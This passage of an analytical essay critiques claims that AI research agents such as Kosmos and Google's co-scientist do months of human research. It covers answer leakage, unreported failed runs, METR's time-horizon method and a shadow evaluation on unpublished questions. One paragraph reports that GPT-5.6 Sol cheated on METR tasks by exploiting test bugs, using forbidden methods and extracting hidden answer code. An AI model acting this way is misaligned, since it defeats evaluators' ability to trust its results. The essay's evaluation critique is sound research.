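| A | 150 | 240 | 1.6 |
| B | 300 | 420 | 1.4 |
| C | 400 | 640 | 1.6 |
| D | 800 | 1,120 | 1.4 |

The raters overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If they estimate that the agent's report would have taken 900 hours, the corrected figure is 600 hours, or 3.4 working months. The ratios in this example are similar, but if they ranged from 0.5 to 4, a single correction would be meaningless, and the developer would have to publish a range at least that wide.

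## Comparing a run with a project people have already finished

A rediscovery test uses a project people have already finished, so nobody has to imagine one. If the agent's report matches the withheld answer, the developer credits the run with the time people took to find that answer.

Rodriques and Hinks call their three matches, each credited with about four months of human work, "much more objective" than their poll. That is true of the matches themselves, because each original result existed before the run and anyone can compare the two. The four-month figure is less reliable. Edison doesn't break it down, but it may come from the questionnaire's item on how long a past claim had taken once the data were in. If so, it still depends on memory, though of a real project, and four calendar months could mean 696 hours of full-time work or, at one day a week, 139. Even at face value, four months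 is a third less than the headline figure.

### Three findings that Kosmos repeated

The brain-cooling run repeated part of a larger study. In *Preoptic activation induces a torpor-like hypothermic and hypometabolic state that is cerebroprotective*, Kamal, Liu and colleagues (2025) activated neurons that regulate body temperature in mice. The mice cooled into a torpor-like state and suffered less brain damage in a stroke model. When the team kept the mice warm, much of the protection disappeared. To find out why cooling protected the brain, the team measured small molecules in the brains of 17 mice.

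Kosmos received those measurements and, like the original team, picked out nucleotide metabolism. Nine of its top fifteen molecules were also in the team's top fifteen. The sizes of the changes agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The R² shows only that Kosmos handled the data properly, because both sets of numbers compare average levels in the same mice and two correct calculations have to agree. The overlap of nine in fifteen is more informative because the ranking depends on statistical choices. The shared explanation, that cooled brains save energy by recycling nucleotides, is also more informative than the R².

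Edison ran Kosmos before the preprint appeared in October 2025, so the software couldn't have found the answer there. But the objective already stated the study's main finding, that activating these neurons protects the brain only if the animal cools, so Kosmos had to explain the finding rather than discover it.

The solar-cell run used data from *Disentangling the Effects of Simultaneous Environmental Variables on Perovskite Synthesis* (Liu, Evans and colleagues, 2025). Perovskites are crystalline materials, and solar cells made from them vary a lot in efficiency even when the recipe stays the same. Liu and colleagues built two chambers to control the air while they coated and heated the cells, then ran five rounds of experiments, using a statistical model to propose the conditions for each new round. Kosmos received the finished dataset. It found, as the team had, that humidity during heating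 mattered most, and that cells failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre.

In the original study, that ranking is an intermediate result. Liu and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient on its own because the variables interact. In one of their models, for example, solvent vapour during coating reduced efficiency only when humidity was high. They then studied such interactions with X-ray measurements at a synchrotron. Kosmos also reported some interactions, and it found that the cells' current fell steadily as solvent vapour increased, which the team hadn't reported. The researchers later confirmed this. So the run covered less than the original project in some respects and more in others. The start of the four months is also unclear, because "once the data were in" has no clear meaning when each round of analysis determines which data to collect next.

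The neuron run used eight connectomes (maps of the connections in a nervous system) from five species. *Physical Network Constraints Define the Lognormal Architecture of the Brain's Connectome* (Piazza, Barabási and colleagues, 2025) had found that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The paper explained this by a growth process in which random changes multiply rather than add. Kosmos reported lognormal distributions and suggested the same kind of process.

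Kosmos's results match the published ones less closely here. It found a scaling law between a neuron's length and its number of synapses in seven of the eight datasets, whereas the preprint reports one in all eight. The researchers also compared Kosmos's fitted averages with the published ones. After they excluded two nonsensical fits from each comparison, the correlation was 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for connections. With at most six datasets left, a correlation of 0.46 could easily be due to chance.

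This preprint also appeared in February 2025, before the training cutoff of the models in Kosmos, so the models may have learned the answer in training. Rodriques and Hinks disclose this when they describe the discovery. But when they later argue for the six-month figure, they treat all three findings as either unpublished at the time of the run or published after the cutoff.

To check whether Kosmos was recalling the preprint, Mitchener and colleagues reran it with models whose training cutoff came before the preprint. It again found the lognormal distributions and the scaling law, which makes simple recall an unlikely explanation for those two results. They don't say whether the rerun also found the growth process.

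The rerun can't correct for hints in the objective. The objective's first two sentences are identical to those of the preprint's abstract, and the abstract's next two sentences give the answer. A model that had seen the abstract in training would have been well placed to continue it. Even a model that hadn't seen it would have learned from the objective that established network models gave conflicting results and that it should consider how neurons develop.

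### What people contributed to a run

The four months and the Kosmos run both start with data in hand, so it is fair to leave the experiments out of both. But in the brain-cooling project, Kosmos also started with a question that people had chosen long before. NIH's grant record *Torpor for cerebroprotection* (2024) already lists the search for protective metabolites as its third aim.

People also knew that each dataset contained a publishable answer. A scientist with new data doesn't know whether it contains one, and may spend four months finding nothing. A test that uses only successful projects can't show what an agent does with a dataset that has no publishable answer. If the agent writes confident reports anyway, someone will have to spend time finding out that they are wrong.

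Knowing the answer makes the report easier to read, too. Each discovery narrative has about 25 claims, so an average Kosmos report has 75 to 100. Someone from the original team can spot the claim they already know in minutes. Mitchener and colleagues say that picking out the valuable discoveries for a new question is slow and takes considerable expertise. In all three rediscoveries, a member of the original team helped to design the case study and evaluated the output.

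Some objectives also contained part of the method. In a run on genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, Kosmos devised a formula for ranking the variants, and the paper describes this as done "without explicit instruction". But the objective included an instruction to rank them by experimental evidence, the probability that a variant is causal, and agreement between different kinds of data. These are the main components of the formula, and Kosmos chose how to combine them.

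Mitchener and colleagues note that preliminary runs for three of the seven discoveries, including the brain-cooling one, differed in focus and results depending on how people had processed the data. A scientist who tries two versions of a dataset and keeps the more interesting report has made a research decision, even if it took only an afternoon.

People intervened most in the run on tau, a protein that builds up in neurons in Alzheimer's disease. Before the run, researchers had arranged the samples in an order that closely follows the build-up of tau. After the 35 cycles, the team wrote new titles and summaries based on the cycle 8 report, which they preferred. They then generated the final report from these summaries and the analyses from every cycle.

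Kosmos still did real analytical work. It proposed looking for a point along the sequence where proteins from the scaffolding around cells begin to decline faster, and it found one. But the published report combines a run with human editing, so it shouldn't count as an example of what a user would get from one prompt.

The ledger below sets out who did what in the published Kosmos runs:

| Stage | People | Kosmos |
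|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose the topic and wrote the objective, sometimes with methods | Proposed the tasks for each cycle |
| Data | Ran the experiments or gathered public datasets | Nothing |
| Preparation | Cleaned, labelled and ordered the data | Checked and rescaled the values |
| Literature | Gave background in the objective | Searched about 1,500 papers |
| Analysis | Warned about known errors and named some software | Wrote and ran about 166 analyses |
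| Selection | Chose which runs and findings to publish | Chose three or four narratives per report |
| Writing | Rewrote titles and summaries in the tau case | Drafted the reports |
| Checking | Compared findings with earlier results and other datasets | Repeated analyses when prompted |

Edison doesn't say how many hours people spent on the work in the middle column, so a reader can't tell whether it took two days or two months per run. If the original teams also had to do some of this work, the four-month comparison credits that part to Kosmos.

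### Discarded runs

The brain-cooling result came after at least one preliminary run. The solar-cell objective includes a warning that Kosmos had "previously miscalculated" one measure of cell performance, which implies an earlier attempt there too. Edison also repeats runs on purpose, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs may not reach the same discoveries.

Repeating runs is fine, but the calculation should include all of them. Suppose a scientist makes three runs and only one is useful. If the useful finding equals six months of human work, the average is two months per run, or 1.3 months using Edison's four-month figure. At the launch price of $200 per run, the three runs cost $600.

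If two of the three runs are useful, the average depends on whether they found different things. Suppose each finding would take a person six months. Two different findings then average four months per run across all three runs, but the same finding twice averages only two. People also go down dead ends, but the length of a human project already includes that time, so leaving out the agent's failed runs would favour the agent.

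Repeated runs also make a match more likely. If each run has a one in three chance of finding the known answer, five independent runs will produce at least one match 87% of the time. The developer can then truthfully report that Kosmos reproduced the finding "in a single run". A scientist who runs it five times on a new question has no known answer to check the five reports against.

Mitchener and colleagues describe three successful rediscoveries but don't say how many they attempted. Three successes in three attempts would be strong evidence that Kosmos can reliably repeat this kind of analysis, while three in twelve would still be interesting but would mean a buyer should expect far less from each run.

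### Google's AI co-scientist and the ten-year problem

A more famous comparison is between two days of computing by Google's AI co-scientist and about a decade of laboratory work. The co-scientist is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In this test, the system proposed an explanation but did no laboratory work.

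José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London tested it on the question of how the same pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, end up in different species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs spread between cells inside protein shells. A shell needs a tail to inject its DNA, and the tails come from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage can usually infect only a narrow range of bacteria, which would be expected to limit the spread of cf-PICIs too.

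The researchers already knew why. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) later published the experiments, which showed that the shells can pick up tails from phages of unrelated species. Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, reports that the team had been thinking about the topic for over ten years. They chose a solved question because the answer to a new one might take years to check. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, give the same reason, but say checking could take decades.

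Within two days the system returned five explanations and ranked the correct one first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether it had had access to his computer, which it had not. The comparison soon appeared in headlines such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

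However, much of the answer was already public. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues had reported in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023) that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take only the tails from phages. Penadés co-wrote the paper, and a preprint had been online since September 2022. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) quotes the writer David Gerard, who objected that Google's system had received the 2023 paper and that the paper contained a version of the hypothesis.

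In a news report reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025), Penadés replied that everything had been published "but in different bits", and that the system had put them together. He added that other AI systems had failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper that described it.

The remaining step was not obvious to the researchers, who at first thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells also pick up tails outside it. The co-scientist may have reasoned past that assumption, or it may have reached the right hypothesis without considering it. Only the first would suggest that it can reason past mistaken assumptions in other problems.

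The wording of the question probably helped as well. The preprint on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), shows that the researchers asked why cf-PICIs "but not other types of PICIs or satellites" are easily found in different species. According to the 2023 paper, cf-PICIs are distinct because they make their own shells and need only a tail. The answer still wasn't inevitable, since another hypothesis for the same question was that cf-PICIs travel partly in small bubbles of bacterial membrane.

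Google has kept the original framing. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system as having reached the hypothesis independently, with minimal background information. In July 2026 Google DeepMind again compared two days with "most of a decade", without mentioning the 2023 paper.

The decade figure compares two different pieces of work. The researchers spent those years finding the question, doing experiments, publishing half of the answer and proving the rest, while the co-scientist started from the published half and proposed the rest. The closest human equivalent is the time the researchers took to get from the first half to the second. The preprint went online in September 2022 and Penadés put the question to the system in 2024, so that step took them at most about 28 months, including the experiments. How long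 they needed just to think of the hypothesis is unknown.

Penadés has said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, which is plausible because a good hypothesis can spare a laboratory many dead ends. But the 2023 paper didn't exist when the ten years of research began, and nobody has shown that the system could have produced the hypothesis without it. The test is therefore weak evidence that two days of computing replaced ten years of research, though it is good evidence that a 2024 system could combine published results into a correct hypothesis that experts took seriously.

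### A cleaner test

Mathematicians have already run a test with sealed answers. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, they set ten research problems that they had kept unpublished and allowed a week for solutions. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia solved six, the best result. A test for data analysis needs more preparation, because the data and the objective can both contain hints, and a partial match is harder to judge than a proof. It could work like this:

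1. *Projects.* An outside group collects finished but unpublished projects, including some that found nothing, together with the hours people logged for the analysis.
2. *Sealed answers.* Each team deposits a list of its findings with the group. Somebody who hasn't seen the list writes the objective.
3. *Leak checks.* The group searches the objective, the data files and the team's earlier papers for the answer, and records which papers the agent opens. It also gives the agent the objective without the data. If the agent still names the finding, the analysis deserves no credit for it.
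4. *Scoring.* Before any run, the group decides which findings count, how close a match has to be, and how much to deduct for false findings. The graders have no connection to the developer or the original teams.
5. *Runs.* The developer fixes the data preparation and the number of runs in advance, leaves the reports unedited, and publishes all of them.

The leak checks would have flagged the 2023 paper in the co-scientist test and the two copied sentences in the neuron objective. The group could still have used either test to support a narrower claim about the part of the answer that wasn't already public, counting only the human time for that part.

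Suppose the group tests an agent on ten projects, with three runs each. Twelve of the 30 runs recover the main finding, and the analysis behind those findings took people an average of 435 hours, or 2.5 working months. The total credit is 12 × 435 = 5,220 hours, which averages 174 hours, or one working month, across all 30 runs. If three runs on the same project find the same thing, a user who buys all three gains even less per run, so the group should also report how many different projects the agent solved.

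Such a test would soon go out of date. Once the teams publish their results, later models may learn them in training, so each new generation of agents would need new projects. Laboratories have plenty of finished analyses that they haven't published, but it would be hard to find teams that had logged their hours.

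## Timing people on the same tasks and the time-horizon measure

Few research teams log their hours, so METR pays people to do tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, in March 2025.

A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A Kosmos run can last 12 hours, but we can't infer anything about its horizon from that.

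### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's procedure has five steps:

1. Collect self-contained tasks whose results software can check. The January 2026 set, version 1.1, has 228 tasks, most of them related to software.
2. Pay skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of two and eight hours, this is four hours.
3. Run each model on every task, typically six to eight times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
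4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR uses the logarithm because the tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty.

In a research note from March 2026, METR (2026) explains that the curve is a logistic function, which is equivalent to:

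p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family (a group of similar tasks), so a family of nine tasks counts as three.

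Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an invented model with h = 40 hours and β = 0.7. For an 80% chance of success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.7 gives 0.138, and multiplying by 40 hours gives about 5.5 hours. A model with a horizon of a full working week would then succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a person less than a day. The result depends heavily on the slope:

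| Chance of success | Horizon if β = 0.7 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 5.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% | 1.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 95% | 36 minutes | 2.1 hours |

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would need about 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no errors in the tasks or their scoring.

The formula also gives the chance of success for a given task length. With β = 0.7, the invented model has a 27% chance of completing a task of one working month (167 hours) and a 9% chance of completing one of 1,044 hours, which is six months by Edison's count. But no task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so both percentages assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

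A 50% success rate can be an average over some tasks that a model passes every time and others that it fails every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A failed task will therefore often fail again when rerun. If research agents behave similarly, five runs on the same question give a scientist fewer than five independent chances of an answer.

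### Where the measurements stand

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities.

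METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more that are open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

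Faisal gives no confidence interval for the working week, but the interval is probably wide. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. In version 1.1, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to 2.3 times the estimate. A proportionally equal interval around 40 hours would run from 21 to 91 hours.

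The estimated doubling time has also changed with the tasks. METR's first paper estimated about seven months for the period since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the estimate fell when METR changed the task set, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits the recent trend, but a difference of a few weeks between two versions means little.

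If the horizon is 40 hours and continues to double every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in about seven and a half months. In January 2026, one of the first paper's authors still gave 2030 as its forecast for that point, based on the slower long-run trend. People who claim that an AI run equals months of work may therefore soon be able to cite a horizon of that length, which makes it more important to know how METR gets its human times.

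### Estimated human times for the longest tasks

Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. The original set had 14 such tasks, six with measured times, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks but had one fewer measured time. Human times in the November 2026 set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. For tasks long enough to matter to a claim about months, METR's method therefore shares a weakness with Edison's poll, because both rely on estimates. However, METR's estimators have a specified task in front of them, and the models it evaluates still have to pass a test.

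In its March note, METR examined how wrong the human times might be by comparing different people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

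Errors of this size probably make the highest horizons too long. Suppose a set has many tasks that really take eight hours and hardly any that take longer. Some of the eight-hour tasks will be wrongly labelled as 20 or 30 hours, and they will outnumber the tasks that really take that long. A model that solves them will be credited with solving longer tasks than it did. METR estimated that correcting for this could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, reduced recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

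In a November 2026 reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, ErnestScribbler found a correction in the opposite direction. METR ignores attempts in which the person failed. But someone who works on a task for ten hours and fails has shown that the task would take them more than ten hours, and counting these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The right size of the correction presumably depends on how many of the failures were of that kind.

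The doubling time is much more stable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, while the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. An error in the human times affects the models' rate of improvement only if it grows or shrinks with task length, because an error that multiplies every time by the same factor moves all the models' horizons up or down together. ErnestScribbler names one error of the first kind that the available data can't test. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and mean that the horizon is really growing faster than METR estimates.

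It also matters who does the task, as it did for Schwartz's physics paper. METR's workers have about five years of relevant experience but little background in each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and expects someone who already knows the project to be faster. A doctoral student in the third year of a thesis knows the project well, so a task that METR counts as 40 hours might take that student much less time.

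### How much the tasks and the curve matter

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. A handful of machine learning tasks caused almost all of this nearly five-hour difference. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time while its predecessor always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of problem.

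Changing the task set can also shift the measured time horizon of the same model. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes under the original version to 3 hours 34 minutes under version 1.1, although the new figure is well within the old confidence interval.

Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. Among the reasonable curves METR tried, the highest 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about one and a half times the lowest.

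Nguyen and Fithian questioned the more basic assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

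This mostly affects the estimates for older models, since the best ones passed 30 minutes long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their plot of the models' estimated abilities looked almost identical to METR's chart of horizons. But they see no reason to expect the relationship between task length and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks. If a 400-hour task is only slightly harder for AI than a 40-hour one, a modest improvement could soon raise the horizon from 40 hours to 400. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while the models continue to get better.

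Cheating is a newer problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Automatic scoring lets evaluators test models on hundreds of tasks, but a pass is evidence of ability only if the model did the task without cheating.

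### Edison's objection

At the end of 2025, METR's highest published time-horizon estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Six working months are more than 200 times as long, so readers will wonder how an agent built from models of that period could do six months of research.

Edison objects that METR's measure is too simple because horizons differ between kinds of task. METR agrees that they differ, as its January warning about domains shows. The warning's author, who also worked on the original paper, wrote that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. The same author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

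These examples support the objection but give little support to the six-month claim. To close the gap, models would need a time horizon 200 times as long in biological data analysis as in software, and the horizons in METR's examples are either similar to the one in software or far shorter. Edison could measure Kosmos's horizon in this field by timing biologists on a range of analyses and running Kosmos on the same ones.

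In some areas, human time may not predict AI success well enough for a time horizon to mean much. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of questions about videos, which found little relationship between the two, and later work that found a weak relationship across many kinds of paid work. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly track the hours they take, didn't correlate with whether a model could do them. If research questions are like this, with some month-long ones easy for AI and some one-day ones impossible, a single time horizon for research would be misleading however carefully METR measured it.

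Edison has a better defence, which is that its step tally adds up many short tasks, while a time horizon concerns a single long one. An agent with a five-hour horizon could complete most of 166 two-hour analyses. That would justify saying that Kosmos does a large volume of analysis, but not that it can carry out a six-month project, in which an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

### What a one-month horizon would leave out

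Suppose METR measures a model next year with a 50% horizon of 167 hours. The model would still fail half of the month-long tasks in METR's set. Errors in research are often hard to spot, and METR notes that some work, especially work with errors of this kind, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than research. Each one has complete instructions and a definite test of success, and needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or decisions. A scientist starting a month of research may first have to decide what would count as an answer. Models do worse on METR's messier tasks, and their scores fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

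Most human projects that last months also involve other people. In January 2026, METR had no tasks in which the model could interact with a person, and a METR author said this made very long horizons ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The difference is large for a doctoral project, because a supervisor who points out in week three that the control group is wrong can save the student four months.

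The November update addresses part of this gap with tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newsroom America nevertheless reports real progress on these tasks, with recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to run. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

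There are only a few of these tasks, and designing evaluations for METR is a specialised job, so they can't show how well models would choose experiments in biology. They are still closer to the difficult part of research than most of the 228 tasks in version 1.1. Mythos 5 showed a similar weakness in June, when it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research and development projects lasting several weeks, even though its tests had found no upper limit on the model's abilities in software.

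It is also unclear how success rates on shorter tasks combine over a longer one. If a month of work consisted of four week-long stages and a model had an independent 50% chance at each, it would complete all four only 6% of the time. The logistic curve with β = 0.7 gives 27% for a task of about the same length. The curve would be closer to the truth if the stages tended to succeed or fail together, as repeated attempts at the same task do. If a person checked each stage and repaired the failures, the project might succeed nearly every time, but the hours of checking and repair would reduce the time saved.

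For this reason, METR warns against converting a horizon directly into a research speed-up. The conversion requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. Doubling the horizon might halve the number of times a person has to step in, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

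### Tasks that companies delegate to their own models

Records from AI companies can help test whether METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work. On 18 November 2026, two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

The investor Ramez Naam estimated the size of the difference from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart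 would predict.

Naam derived the longer horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure them directly, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. An even larger ratio in the same article, 133 for OpenAI, uses an estimate for the most advanced models of 1 September instead of matching the models, so it mixes two differences. Naam also answers a critic's objection about impossible tasks. Employees may ask a model for things that nobody could do, whereas METR tries to give models tasks that people can complete.

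The choice of 80% also matters, because the gap between benchmarks and real work could be a good deal smaller at 50%. If β is 0.7, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of just under two hours. If success in real work falls off more gradually, with β = 0.4, the same 80% horizon corresponds to a 50% horizon of about eight and a half hours. A smaller gap at 50% wouldn't help a manager who needs reliable results, but it would make the two sets of data easier to reconcile.

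Given METR's own warnings, one would expect some gap, since employees' requests depend on context and rarely come with an automatic test. The 80% figure is probably more useful to someone who wants to delegate research. If a scientist divides a working month into 16-minute tasks and gives them all to a model that succeeds on 80%, about 125 of the 626 results will be failures, and the scientist will have to find out which ones.

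## Giving agents and researchers the same open problem

Most tasks that people delegate to a model are pieces of a project. To find out whether an agent can do a whole project, an evaluator can give it an open problem that researchers are also working on and compare the results. This also avoids measuring research in months of a graduate student's time, which is a poor unit.

### What a student's month contains

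A doctoral student's month contains a lot besides research. An invented second-year student in biology might divide the 174 hours of a working month like this:

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Courses, teaching and seminars | 40 |
| Learning methods and background | 45 |
| Waiting for samples, approvals and computing jobs | 20 |
| Choosing and narrowing the question | 15 |
| Skilled work on the question | 54 |

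A research agent could replace the 54 hours of skilled work and perhaps some of the 15 hours spent on the question. It shouldn't get credit for the time the student spent on courses or the days when a late delivery stalled the human project. Six months like this one contain 324 hours of skilled work, or 1.9 working months.

The 45 hours of learning are harder to classify, because a laboratory would have needed them if a new student had done the work but not if an experienced analyst had. Edison's phrase "a PhD or postdoctoral scientist" covers both, though Schwartz's estimates for the physics paper suggest that the time each would take can differ severalfold.

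People usually choose the research question, as they did in the published Kosmos runs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty and generality low. The kind of research the agent did still changed with the one or two sentences that set its area.

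A real month of work also divides between tasks differently from the months implied by a step tally. At the rate Tenopir and colleagues found among US faculty, reading takes about 11 hours, or 6% of a working month, but it makes up more than half of the Kosmos tally.

People's speed also varies a great deal. If the logarithms of METR's attempt times follow a bell curve, with 80% of the times within a factor of three of the task's true length, the logarithms have a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.28, or about 0.86. For two people picked at random, the slower would typically take 2.3 times as long as the faster, and in one pair in ten the slower would take more than seven times as long. Some of this variation is luck rather than skill. But most of METR's tasks involved software and lasted hours, and thesis projects probably vary more.

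Months of PhD work also train a researcher, which may be worth more to a university than the papers. A department that replaced all its students' research with agent runs would soon have few people able to judge the resulting reports. The best direct comparison so far depended on such people, because each grader had spent months on the question they were grading.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

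Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. The agent did not see the papers or their findings. The teams that wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

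One question was whether a language model's character traits, such as formality or caution, can be measured and controlled separately by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about models that predict from tables of data without being retrained for each table. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. It also had to justify the design theoretically and show why it worked particularly well for this type of model.

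The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. For each question it had $3,000 of model use, further credit for GPU experiments, open web access, and five days, which the organisers later extended to six. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a more readable paper.

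Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on traits scored 2 and the paper on the alarm scored 1. The graders rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. David Africa, who graded the traits paper, thought the agent seemed to have chosen its traits and measures after seeing the results.

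The agent did the engineering well. It repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and impressed both graders with its literature review. Its first hypotheses resembled the ones the human teams had started with, but it gave up on them far too quickly, often after a small test on artificial or hand-picked data. In the traits project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the alarm project, it rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then kept the same approach for the more than 100 hours that remained. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

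Criticism didn't help the agent much. Its own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, whereas a doctoral student who received the same review fifteen times would probably have consulted a supervisor.

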